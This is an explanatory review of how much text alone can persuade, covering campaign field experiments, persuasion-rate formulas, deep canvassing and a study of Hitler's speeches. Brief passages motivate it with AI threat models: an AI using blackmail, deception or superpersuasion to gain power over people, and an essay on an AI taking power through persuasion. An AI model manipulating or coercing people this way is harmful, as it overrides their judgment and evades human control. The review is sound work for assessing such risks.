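# How Much Can Words Alone Persuade? Evidence on the Upper Limit of Text-Only Influence

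## What a limit on persuasion would be, and how influence is measured

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes or does by sending them messages. Advertisers, campaigners and social scientists have tried to measure its effects since the early twentieth century. They can now also study chatbots, which can hold written conversations with millions of people at once. A chatbot has no body and, unless someone gives it access to money, can influence people only through the text it sends. How far can text alone change what people believe and do?

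AI developers want a number for this limit because some of them have tied safety decisions to one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains an exploratory threshold for models able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a model announced that autumn, still has a chapter on that threshold. A number would also help governments decide whether to restrict automated canvassing or spend money protecting people from chatbot fraud, since both make more sense if a chatbot could persuade one person in three than if it could persuade one in three hundred.

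### The average, the record and the ceiling

People who argue about the limit on persuasion often confuse three quantities: the average effect in the studies done so far, the largest effect in any of those studies, and the largest effect that any message or conversation could have for a given audience, outcome and period. Only the third is a ceiling, and nobody has ever observed one.

Suppose twenty research teams each test a different leaflet, and every leaflet truly raises support for a proposal by 5 percentage points. (For a yes/no outcome, one percentage point is one person in a hundred.) Each team's estimate has a standard error of 2 points because of sampling. The average of the twenty estimates will be close to 5, but the largest will typically be near 9, by luck alone. We can't tell from either figure what a better writer would have achieved with the same leaflet, or what a three-hour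 conversation would have done.

The record can therefore exceed the true effect of the message that set it, and it can also fall far short of what a better message would do. Once other researchers have repeated the result, it sets a lower bound on the limit. If a conversation really has moved an audience by 10 points, the limit for that audience is at least 10 points. The 2026 trials of AI systems against expert human persuaders can raise this lower bound, but they can't show where the limit is. Believers in superpersuasion, meaning persuasive ability well beyond that of the most persuasive humans, disagree with sceptics about how far the limit lies above the record.

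The scale used to measure agreement also sets a maximum effect, which is easy to mistake for a limit on persuasion. If people's average agreement with a claim is already 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, no message can raise it by more than 30 points, but the most that words could raise it may be far less.

A limit on persuasion means very little without a stated outcome, such as a belief, an attitude given in a survey, a vote, a sum of money or a dangerous act. Some messages work on nearly everyone. If passengers hear that their train now leaves from platform 4, nearly all of them will walk there, but almost none will hand over their savings if asked in the same number of words. A change in one outcome also doesn't produce a fixed change in another. Somebody can move from 50 to 60 on an attitude scale and vote exactly as before.

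The limit also depends on the audience, since party members and undecided voters differ greatly in how much their views can shift. It depends too on the length of contact, which may be one paragraph or a year of daily messages, and on when the effect is measured. Durability is the share of the immediate effect that researchers can still measure at a stated later date, so an effect of 10 points that has shrunk to 4 a month later has a durability of 40% at one month. A usable limit would state, for example, that among undecided adults in one country, no text conversation of up to twenty minutes could raise a candidate's share of the vote, measured a week later, by more than a given number of percentage points.

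### What "communication alone" leaves out

Communication alone means influence through words, without money, force or physical presence on the persuader's side. This excludes much of what makes human persuaders effective. A canvasser stands on the doorstep, where it is awkward to shut the door on her. A car dealer can offer a test drive, and an employer can offer a salary. The definition also excludes the power to distribute a message widely, as when a government puts its poster on every street corner.

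In *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence, the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) define persuasion in nearly the same way. They count a message as persuasive communication if its sender has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, whether the message works by informing or in some other way. They exclude payment and outright coercion because these are not messages.

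Some writers on AI risk reject that line and count blackmail, bribery and deception as superpersuasion, because the result is the same. An engineer who gives away a password under threat has still given it away. On this view, an AI system that could discover people's secrets could easily gain power over them, and a study of friendly argument misses most of the danger. Their opponents reply that a test involving bribes measures the effect of the money. If researchers give a model $10,000 and it buys a favour, they learn the price of the favour, and a person with the same budget could have bought it too. A compromise is to measure the cost per person persuaded. Bribes then count, but their full price is included, so a system that gets the same result with a few cents' worth of text ranks far higher.

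For a ceiling on words, the reply about bribes seems right. A bribe's effect depends on the sum, so any limit on that effect is not a limit on words. But the reply does not justify excluding deception. A system that promises a payment with no money to make it is using only words, as is one that bluffs a threat. A real threat usually goes beyond communication alone, because it depends on harm the sender can carry out. Blackmail over a true secret is harder to classify, because the harm consists of sending another message. Anyone assessing the danger of a particular system should include all of these. Anyone quoting a ceiling for communication alone should say whether it includes blackmail. Experiments are unlikely to show how much blackmail would add, because ethics boards are unlikely to approve blackmailing participants.

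### Experiments and average effects

DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a 1912 study in which Shryer put a code in each classified advertisement for a mail-order business and counted the customers who quoted it. The counts showed which advertisements drew the most replies, but could not show how many of those customers would have bought without seeing an advertisement.

A randomized experiment supplies the missing comparison. Researchers randomly assign participants either to receive the message or to a control group that does not, then measure the same outcome in everyone. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything else, so a difference too large for chance to explain is the effect of the message. Google DeepMind (2026) used this design to study manipulation by AI. Its researchers recorded each participant's attitude, then randomly assigned participants to a comparison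 condition without AI or to one of two AI conditions, labelled "non-explicit steering" and "explicit steering". Afterwards they measured attitudes again, along with behaviour.

Results without clean random assignment can be hard to interpret. Between 1962 and 1964, the brewer Anheuser-Busch set different levels of advertising in different markets and found that sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less. It then cut its advertising in most markets. DellaVigna and Gentzkow urge caution about marketing studies of this kind, partly because the researchers often did not explicitly randomize.

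The basic result of an experiment is the average treatment effect, which is the mean outcome of people who got the message minus the mean outcome of a comparable group who did not. If participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the control group averages 50 and the treated group 57, the average treatment effect is 7 percentage points. A percentage point here is one unit of agreement, so the effect does not show how many people changed sides.

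Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the average effect by the outcome's standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their mean. The result, called the standardized effect size, lets them compare effects measured on a seven-point questionnaire with effects measured on a 100-point slider. With a standard deviation of 28, the 7-point effect has a standardized size of 0.25. But the standardized size also depends on how much answers vary within the group. If they spread only half as widely, the same 7-point effect has a standardized size of 0.5.

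### The persuasion rate

A gain of 4 percentage points is a different achievement where 40% of people already agree than where 90% do. The persuasion rate takes this into account. It is the share of people reached, among those not already convinced, whom the message changed. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate it, in percent, as

$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

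Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the persuader wants, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares of each group who received the message, and $y_0$ is the share who would have done it without any message. Researchers often do not know $y_0$ and use $y_C$ instead, which introduces little error if hardly anyone in the control group received the message or if the effect is small.

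Take a candidate with 40% support in the control group and 44% in the treatment group, where everyone in the treatment group saw the message and nobody in the control group did. The difference in exposure is then 1, and

$$f = 100 \times \frac{0.44 - 0.40}{1} \times \frac{1}{1 - 0.40} = 100 \times \frac{4}{60} \approx 6.7$$

Out of every 100 people, 60 were not supporters, and the message won a net 4 of them.

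A message can have a small overall effect but a high persuasion rate if it reached few of the people it was meant for. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by 1 percentage point. If only 10% of the treatment group received it, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. Such gaps in exposure are common. In an experiment with more than 1.5 million Yahoo users, only 64% of those assigned to see a retailer's advertisements actually saw any. When nobody knows how many people a message reached, DellaVigna and Gentzkow set the difference in exposure to 1, which gives a lower bound on the persuasion rate.

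The choice of measure can even reverse which group seems more influenced. A women's clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues over eight months and others 12. The extra catalogues raised purchases by 5% among customers who had bought often in the past and by 14% among those who had bought less often, so they seem to have worked better on the less frequent buyers. But the persuasion rate, which counts how many additional customers bought anything at all, was higher for the frequent buyers, at 7.0% compared with 4.3%.

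The formula comes from a simple model in which a message reaches a random share $e_i$ of group $i$ and converts a constant fraction $f$ of the unconvinced people it reaches, so that $y_i = y_0 + e_i f (1 - y_0)$. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's and rearranging gives the formula. If exposure is not random, the formula can be badly wrong. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, a peer-reviewed paper on the measure, defines the causal persuasion rate as the probability that a person acts with the message, given that the same person would not have acted without it. The paper shows that the usual formula generally does not estimate this quantity and often overstates it.

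This could happen with the mailing if the 10% who received it were unusually reluctant voters, of whom only half would have voted anyway. A gain of 1 point in the whole group is a gain of 10 points among the recipients. Of every 100 recipients, 50 would not have voted without the mailing, and it persuaded 10 of them, so the true rate is 20%. The formula still gives 50%, because it uses the share of non-voters in the whole group.

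Backlash causes an error in the opposite direction. In the candidate example, the message may have won over 6 people and driven away 2 who already supported her. The net gain is still 4, so the formula still gives 6.7%, although the message persuaded 6 of the 60, or 10%.

### A shift in the mean and the number of people converted

On attitude scales, an average and a head count can differ even more. In a hypothetical example, 100 people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. The table shows three ways a message could raise their average rating by 10 points.

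| Who moves | Rating before | Rating after | Shift in the mean | New supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 10 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 people, by 50 | 30 | 80 for those 20, 30 for the other 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Everyone, by 10, starting near the middle | 45 | 55 | 10 | 100 |

If a study reports only the average, readers cannot tell which of these cases occurred. A headline that turns "10 points" into "one person in ten" does not accurately describe any of them.

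Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, holds that everyone responds to persuasive information by updating in the same direction and by about the same amount. If he is right, the average effect describes nearly everyone, and new supporters are mostly people who were already close to supporting the position. The claim is very hard to check for individuals because nobody can both receive a message and not receive it. Asking people for a rating before and after the message helps somewhat. But people's ratings drift by a few points between surveys even when no one has tried to persuade them, so a researcher cannot treat each person's change as the effect of the message.

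The average effect is least informative for dangerous acts. Suppose a conversation leads one person in 1,000 to do something dangerous and does not affect the other 999. The average treatment effect is 0.1 percentage points, and an experiment with 500 people in the treatment group will probably contain no cases. If the same system talks to ten million people like them, the expected number of cases is 10,000.

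## Election campaigns: doorstep visits, text messages and advertisements

Some American election campaigns have let political scientists measure how well they win votes through field experiments, in which the campaign contacts randomly chosen voters before a real election. These campaigns have money, employ experienced professionals and strongly want to win, but they change almost nobody's vote in the last weeks before a general election.

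### The 49 field experiments

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing experiments with nine of their own. They found the 40 by starting from a published list, writing to several academic mailing lists and asking the researchers behind most of the studies whether anything was missing. They included tests of mail, phone calls, canvassing, television, online advertisements and leaflets if the design could separate the effect of the contact from everything else happening in the race. Most of these designs were randomized. When researchers had highlighted a responsive subgroup that they had not named in advance, Kalla and Broockman used the average for everyone instead, because a researcher who looks at enough subgroups will find one that seems persuadable by chance.

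For contact in the last two months before a general election, the pooled effect was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.29 to 0.55. At the central estimate, a campaign wins one vote for about every 800 people it contacts, and at the upper end of the interval it wins one for about every 175. If half of those contacted already supported the candidate, 0.13 points is a persuasion rate of about 0.3% among the rest. Unpublished work would probably not raise the figure, because the search found at least five experiments with null results that nobody had written up.

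However, the pooled figure depends heavily on one study. A mail experiment that Gerber published in 2004 had an estimated effect of 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.48 to 0.50, far narrower than any other. If the 29 estimates are weighted by precision, this one gets about 72% of the weight. The other 28 average about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. That is still a small effect, but the evidence from the other campaigns is less precise than the published interval suggests.

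Evidence on face-to-face contact was especially poor. The eight existing studies of personal contact near election day found an average effect of −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, a national canvassing organization, during the 2015 and 2016 elections. The organization recruited voters by mail for online surveys with dozens of questions on many subjects, so that participants would not connect the surveys with the canvassers. Canvassers then knocked on these voters' doors, confirmed who had answered, and delivered either the persuasive script or a placebo message. The follow-up surveys went only to voters who had come to the door, so those who were never reached could not dilute the result.

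In the persuasive script, the canvasser asked voters which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they currently preferred. She said her organization did not belong to any party, then described the candidates' records on the issue the voter had named. Across the randomized experiments measured within two months of the 2016 election, the effect was about −0.25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1. When Kalla and Broockman combined their late-campaign studies with the earlier ones, the estimated effect of personal contact was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

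Poor canvassing does not explain this. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. In North Carolina's 2016 general election, it raised turnout by nearly 2 points but did not change people's choice of candidate.

### Early contact, primaries and ballot measures

Campaign contact had more effect when it came early. In general elections, contact more than two months before the vote moved support by 2.13 points (interval −0.20 to 4.45) when researchers measured the effect immediately. Kalla and Broockman found four studies, two of them their own, in which researchers had measured early effects again later. Three of these also showed the effect of the same kind of contact near election day. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

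| Contact | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured again later | Contact near election day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative elections | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, election for governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate election, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislative election, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

The television effect had disappeared within a week. Kalla and Broockman interpret the pattern as decay, which is probably right, but the numbers may exaggerate how much the effects shrank. All four campaigns had a large first result, and large first results are partly luck, so a second measurement would tend to be smaller even if nobody had returned to their earlier view. The second measurements also have standard errors of 1.4 to 3.4 points, so an effect of a point or two could have survived.

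Contact also had larger effects where voters could not use party labels to choose. In ballot measures, where people vote on a proposal, the pooled effect was 3.23 points, with an interval from 1.44 to 5.03. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, it was 4.51, with an interval from −1.40 to 10.42. Kalla and Broockman call both effects clear, but the interval for primaries includes zero, so the evidence for an effect there depends partly on their own result in Philadelphia.

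They attribute the difference to the information voters already have. By the last weeks of a general election, voters have heard the main arguments in the news for months, and most people can tell from the party label which candidate they will prefer, so a canvasser has little to add. In a primary or a vote on a proposal, voters can't rely on the party label in this way, and a new argument can still decide their vote.

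Campaigns sometimes found persuadable voters late in a general election, but only after unusual effort. In 2016, Working America used early experiments to identify which kinds of voters responded, then sent its canvassers to them. In a brief for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that this targeting gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition. The more cautious academic paper puts the effect of the targeted presidential canvass in Ohio at 2.75 points, with an interval from 0.30 to 5.20, and notes that late successes like this could be flukes. The estimate comes from comparing changes over time between visited and unvisited voters, without random assignment.

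It can be hard to guess which audience a message will persuade. In North Carolina, Working America used leaflets that attacked the Republican governor over a law on transgender people's use of bathrooms. The leaflets seemed to increase support for his opponent among Black voters and reduce it among white voters, which the organization learned only by running an experiment.

### Testing advertisements one at a time

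Field experiments on television are expensive, so most tests of advertisements use surveys in which participants watch a video and answer questions straight afterwards. These conditions make persuasion easier, because viewers are paying attention and have no time to forget what they saw.

*The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments run in 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. The researchers tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people, with a car insurance advertisement as the placebo. On average, an advertisement moved the candidate's rating by 0.049 points in the intended direction on a scale from 1 to 5. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

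The researchers found little sign that the small average hid large effects on a few people, or a few very effective advertisements among many useless ones. Advertisements attacking a candidate worked about as well as those praising one, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts. This fits Coppock's earlier argument that persuasive information moves nearly everyone by about the same amount. The true effects on voting intention had an estimated standard deviation of 2 points across experiments, so an effect of 4 or 5 points from one advertisement would not be surprising, but an effect of 20 would be.

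The experiments also show how selective publication can mislead. If journals had published only the statistically significant results on candidates' ratings, readers would have seen one large success and three large failures, and theorists could have invented an explanation for each. The largest positive estimate was 0.432 scale points, nearly nine times the average. The original paper reported it as above 0.5, but a later list of *Errata* corrected this and seven other numbers without changing any conclusion.

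A much larger collection of tests comes from the campaigns. In 2018 and 2020, Democratic and allied campaigns hired a company called Swayable to test their videos before broadcast. Swayable later gave researchers the results of all 146 experiments on videos about candidates, covering 617 advertisements, so neither the campaigns nor the company could hide the failures. Viewers saw either an advertisement or a public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate from 0 to 10. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, so a point measures stated likelihood rather than a percentage of voters.

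The first two columns of figures below are the researchers' estimates. The last column, calculated from them, is the expected effect of the best of 20 advertisements, assuming that true effects follow a bell curve and the campaign can identify the best one without error.

| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | Expected best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the presidency, 2018 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
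| Below the presidency, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Presidential, 2020 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Choosing advertisements well can therefore roughly double their effect. This is very valuable to a campaign buying millions of views, and the researchers' simulations suggest that a typical Senate campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on testing. Even so, the best of the 20 presidential advertisements had an effect of less than 2 points, in a setting that favors larger effects.

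Nobody could reliably tell in advance which advertisements would work best. Research assistants coded each video for features that academics and consultants consider important, such as its tone, its use of facts and the person delivering the message. In 39 comparisons across elections, the only consistent result was that pushier advertisements improved candidates' ratings more in both sets of 2020 races. They did not consistently have a larger effect on voting intention.

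The effects seem to be no larger outside surveys. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned precincts to receive advertisements that made more than 1.1 million impressions, then measured the Democratic share of the actual vote. They estimated a small effect with fairly high precision.

### Mail and text messages

Canvassers add a face and a voice to their words, and television adds pictures and music. Text messages would better isolate the effect of words, but none of the 49 experiments used them. The nearest substitute is printed mail, a static message that the reader cannot answer.

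The eleven estimates for mail from the last two months of general elections average about 0.2 points when weighted by precision, although Gerber's very large experiment again dominates the average. Mail had larger effects in votes on ballot measures. Kalla and Broockman list estimates for mailings on 12 measures, and ten of the estimates lie between 1.6 and 2.8 points. A few printed pages can evidently sway about two voters in a hundred when no party label favors the other side.

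The most successful mailing in a general election gave voters information they did not have. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion rights group surveyed voters to find those who supported abortion rights, many of whom did not realize that the Republican senator did not consistently share their view. The group wrote to tell them, and the letters reduced his support by 3.9 points (interval 1.16 to 6.64). The same letter could not have worked on voters who already knew his record, and it might have increased his support among voters who opposed abortion.

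A campaign text that reminds a supporter to vote can change her behaviour without changing her preference, so a gain in turnout should not be counted as a gain in persuasion. The effect of a text from a friend also depends partly on the friendship, because the recipient knows the sender, may owe him a favour and may expect him to ask later whether she voted. An experiment with friends' messages would test what text can do between people who already trust each other, and a stranger or a chatbot would not start with that trust.

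### Deep canvassing and the retracted study

The largest lasting effects in this literature come from deep canvassing, a different kind of doorstep conversation. According to Scientific American, the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed the method after California voters approved a ban on same-sex marriage. In late 2014 *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green reporting that a short conversation of this kind had a lasting effect on people's views of same-sex marriage.

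Broockman and Kalla tried to repeat the result and found problems with the data. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) reports that *Science* retracted the paper within months, after LaCour had admitted to falsifying details of the study. Anyone who had used the study to estimate the limit on persuasion would have relied on an effect that nobody had measured. Fraud, like luck, can produce the largest effect in a set of studies. This is a bigger problem for estimating a maximum than an average of many studies, because the maximum may rest entirely on one bad result.

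Broockman and Kalla (2016) then tested the method themselves in Miami, where activists feared a backlash against a new law protecting transgender people from discrimination. The conversations lasted about 10 minutes and followed a set order:

1. The canvasser knocked unannounced, confirmed the voter's name and said that she was a volunteer for a local LGBT organization.
2. She told the voter that he might have to vote on whether to repeal the law, and asked for his views.
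3. She showed a video with arguments on both sides and defined the word "transgender". Canvassers who were transgender said so.
4. She asked the voter to describe a time when other people had judged him negatively for being different.
5. She encouraged him to see a likeness between that experience and the experiences of transgender people.
6. She asked whether the conversation had changed his mind, and how.

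In this method, the voter does much of the talking. Broockman and Kalla drew on laboratory findings that attitudes change more durably when people think actively about a message, but they could not confirm that active thinking was why the method worked.

The researchers wrote to 68,378 registered voters, and 1,825 completed the first survey, which appeared unrelated to canvassing. They randomly assigned these people's households to either the conversation being tested or a placebo conversation about recycling, and canvassers reached 501 people at the door. Follow-up surveys began three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later.

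The conversation made people about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a "feeling thermometer", a survey question on which people rate their warmth towards a group. By comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The treated group remained more accepting in every survey. The conversations worked whether or not the canvasser was transgender, and they worked on both Democrats and Republicans.

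The effect on support for the law was less certain, and the first two follow-up surveys found none. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know the word "transgender", so they registered a plan to define it in the third survey. In that survey, treated voters' support for the law was 0.36 points higher on a scale from −3 to +3. All participants then watched an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups but was still 0.40 points higher among treated voters, and 0.30 points higher at three months. These last two differences are statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

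The participants were also unusual, because fewer than 3% of the people invited had answered the first survey, and those who did might be more willing than most to discuss a sensitive subject with a stranger. The study supports the method, but it doesn't confirm LaCour's numbers, because it concerned a different prejudice in a different city. Retraction Watch nonetheless presented it as evidence that the retracted finding had been right.

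Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, report three later and larger field experiments on attitudes to transgender people and unauthorized immigrants, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. They conclude that exchanging personal stories without judgment can durably reduce hostility to such groups. In later experiments, Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, separately tested three kinds of storytelling that earlier conversations had combined. The evidence supported "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experiences of someone from the group. This is encouraging for text, because a story can be told in writing without a volunteer on the doorstep.

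### Do small effects mean a low ceiling?

One argument that the upper limit on persuasion is low is based on campaigns' incentives. A message that persuaded 10 voters in 100 would win most close elections, so campaigns have a strong reason to look for one, and their rivals would copy it as soon as it worked. Professionals have tried for decades and still persuade almost nobody in the last weeks before an election, so perhaps no such message exists.

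This is good evidence against a message that has a 10-point effect and that a campaign could easily find and print on a leaflet, since an effect that large would show up even in a crude experiment. It is much weaker evidence that campaigns are already as persuasive as they could be. The advertisement tests show that neither consultants nor theorists can predict which version will work, so they have probably not found the best one. Kalla and Broockman expect that better methods may exist, and point out that psychological research greatly improved campaigns' methods for raising turnout, including forms of contact that had seemed weak.

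Inattention does not explain all of the small effects, although sceptics of a low ceiling on persuasion often cite it. It may explain the results for mail and online advertisements, but not the canvassing results, which come from people who stood at the door and talked. It also does not explain the small effects in the 2016 advertisement tests, where more than 90% of treated viewers reported seeing a campaign advertisement.

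Competing messages are a better explanation, probably because voters had already heard the arguments elsewhere and kept what they wanted from them. Too many visits are a less likely cause. If they were the problem, a first visit should have had a large effect, yet most voters in the Working America studies had received no other persuasive visit. If voters already knew the arguments, a more eloquent persuader with the same facts would gain little, but one who could find a fact that a particular voter lacked might do much better, as the Oregon mailing did.

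Firm party loyalty would limit any persuader, and the stronger results in primaries and ballot measures suggest that it matters. But if loyalty were the only limit, independents should be easy to persuade. Kalla and Broockman found no consistent effect among them, and neither did Coppock and his co-authors. In the Swayable tests, independents moved only somewhat more than partisans.

Nearly all of these experiments also measure the effect of one extra contact on top of everything else the voter has seen. Fifty advertisements might have a much larger effect than one, or hardly any larger. Kalla and Broockman suggest randomly assigning whole campaign strategies to districts, which would measure a campaign's total effect directly.

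A persuader that could talk for an hour, answer each voter's own reasons and test thousands of messages could escape some of these limits, and researchers have begun to try this with AI systems that discuss candidates. It would still face voters who already know the arguments and support a party. To move 10 votes in 100 with a single late contact, its effect would have to be about six times the top of the interval for personal contact. That seems unlikely for a presidential vote in October, but less so for a proposal that few people have thought about, or for feelings towards a group, where a 10-minute conversation with a volunteer had effects that lasted three months.

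## Hitler's speeches, Father Coughlin's broadcasts and other famous persuaders

People who expect AI systems to become far more persuasive than any human often point to leaders who won enormous followings. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist doubted that an AI could be more persuasive than those leaders. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI as persuasive as L. Ron Hubbard, the science fiction writer who founded Scientology, but was sceptical of a "super-Hubbard" whose cult would attract even people who don't like cults.

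The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks the most extreme case so far is also the maximum. He also argued that Hubbard is not the most extreme case, because people stop using the term "cult leader" for anyone above his level, where Alexander places Hitler. An art school had rejected Hitler, he was neither rich nor especially clever, and the party he joined had 55 members. Alexander says Hitler was dictator of Germany about ten years later, though it took a little over thirteen. He cites stories of people who hated Hitler, went to a speech out of curiosity and came away pledging their lives to him. He adds that there has "only been one Hitler", although racism and discontent have existed everywhere.

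Alexander ranks Mohammed above Hitler as a persuader. He calls Mohammed a genius at creating movements, without suggesting that he was evil or manipulative. Mohammed was a merchant who began by converting his family and friends. After his city drove him out, he converted another city and returned leading an army. He ruled Arabia when he died at 62, and about a fifth of the world's population now reveres him. Alexander concludes that the level to worry about is the one above Mohammed.

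Alexander ranks these people by what they came to control, which is a poor measure of how well their words worked. Some of that control came through military force, and most Muslims today were born to Muslim parents. Even *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay arguing that an AI could take power through persuasion, says that converts are hard to win and that religions grow mainly in other ways, such as high birth rates and conquest. Alexander also cites historians' estimate of 90% wartime approval for Hitler, but by then his government could imprison people for criticizing him.

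Hitler's influence on voters before 1933 is easier to test, because Germany still held competitive elections and published the results by district. Those results are also relevant to Nostalgebraist's doubt that a cult could attract everyone. In July 1932, when the Nazi party had its best result in a free election, more than 60% of voters chose other parties.

### Comparing places that Hitler visited with places he did not

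In March 1927, Bavaria lifted a two-year ban on Hitler's public speaking. Between then and the March 1933 election, he made 455 public appearances, attended by an estimated 4.5 million people at least. The Nazi vote share rose from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932. Many historians have inferred from this rise that the speeches worked.

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether the Nazi vote grew more where Hitler spoke. They recorded the date and place of every appearance and linked them to election results from about 1,000 counties and county boroughs. They counted a county or borough as visited if its centre was within 10 kilometres of a speech he had given since the previous election.

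Simply comparing visited and unvisited places would mislead, because the Nazis chose where Hitler went. He tended to go to populous areas and, after he began travelling by plane in 1932, to places near an airfield. City voters were on average less favourable to the Nazis than country voters. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely each place was to receive a visit, using its population, distance to an airfield, local party membership, earlier results, earlier visits and speeches by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker. They then paired each visited place with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit, and dropped visited places that had no good match. They did not use places just outside the 10-kilometre circle as matches, since people there might have travelled to the speech.

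The last step, called difference-in-differences, compares how much the vote changed in each group. Between the 1930 and July 1932 elections, the Nazi share of eligible voters rose by 19.3 percentage points in the matched unvisited places and 17.0 points in the matched visited places, so the estimated effect is −2.3 points. Comparing changes removes any lasting difference between the places, and subtracting the change in unvisited places removes the effect of whatever was happening everywhere, such as rising unemployment. The method assumes that without the speeches, the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Selb and Munzert found that the groups had followed similar trends before the parliamentary elections of 1932 and 1933, but they could not check this for the other two elections.

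The table gives their matched estimates in percentage points of eligible voters. The intervals are calculated from their standard errors.

| Election | Change in unvisited places | Extra change in visited places | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, September 1930 | +12.7 | +0.4 | −2.0 to 2.8 |
| President, second round, April 1932 | +4.0 | +1.2 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| Parliament, July 1932 | +19.3 | −2.3 | −4.1 to −0.5 |
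| Parliament, November 1932 | −4.9 | +0.2 | −0.6 to 1.0 |
| Parliament, March 1933 | +11.1 | +0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 |

The precision-weighted average of the four parliamentary estimates is almost exactly zero, with an interval of about −0.6 to 0.6 if the estimates are independent. The Nazi vote grew enormously in 1930 and July 1932, but it grew about as much in places with no Hitler speech nearby.

The 1932 presidential election is the exception. In the first round, the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, won 49.5% and Hitler 30.1%. Hindenburg did not campaign himself, and he issued an emergency decree that limited campaigning before the second round to six days. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances in that time, up to five in a day. Hertie School's *Hitler’s campaign appearances had little effect on election results*, a press release about the study, reports that he gained one to two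 percentage points near the speeches. If we count everyone in the visited places as reached, the estimate of 1.2 points gives a minimum persuasion rate of about 1.6%.

This effect made almost no difference to the result. About 32 counties and boroughs lay near the venues, with perhaps four million eligible voters. If the effect was the same in all of them, the speeches won Hitler about 50,000 votes. He gained more than two million votes between the rounds and still lost the election.

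Selb and Munzert suggest that the speeches worked in April because the campaign was short and one-sided, so the effect had no time to fade and the opponent did little to offset it. This fits the rapid decay that Kalla and Broockman found in American campaigns. But when Selb and Munzert looked only at speeches from the last weeks before each parliamentary election, the results were inconclusive. Speeches in the final two weeks before the 1930 election had an estimated effect of 7.5 points, the largest in the study, but that estimate is based on only eight visited counties. With speeches from the final four weeks, the estimate was −1.7 points.

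Hitler's speeches probably did not repel voters in July 1932, despite the negative figure. Before matching, the estimate was −3.8 points, because he tended to speak where the Nazi vote was growing more slowly for other reasons. Matching removed some of this difference but may not have removed all of it. A similar remaining bias in the other elections could hide a positive effect of a point or two, but would be less likely to hide one of 10 points. Other checks also count against a large effect. Places with three or more speeches did not differ systematically from places with one, and neither did places with crowds of over 20,000 from those with crowds of under 5,000.

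Some of the effects may not have come from words. In 1930, turnout in places Hitler visited was 2.4 points lower than the comparison predicts. The Communist vote seems to have suffered, while the Nazi share of eligible voters hardly changed. Selb and Munzert connect this with historians' accounts of organized Nazi violence around campaign events, which could have kept opponents at home. Because fewer people voted, a researcher who looked only at shares of votes cast might have credited the speeches with persuading voters.

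### What the election results cannot show

Selb and Munzert had no record of who attended or how any individual voted. If a speech drew 12,000 people from a county with 100,000 eligible voters and persuaded 600 of them to vote Nazi, the party's share would rise by 0.6 points, which is at the top of the combined interval for the parliamentary elections. The results are therefore consistent with a speaker converting one listener in twenty at a single event, far more than the average late campaign contact did in the American experiments. He may also have converted nobody, because the hall was full of people who already supported him.

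The comparison also can't detect votes that newspaper reports of the speeches won across the whole country, since visited and unvisited places would have gained together. Selb and Munzert think this effect was small because, before 1933, the Nazis had little access to radio, their national newspaper had a low circulation, most other coverage was hostile, and the German press was split into many regional papers. These are good reasons to doubt that publicity explains the whole rise in the Nazi vote, but they don't show how large its effect was.

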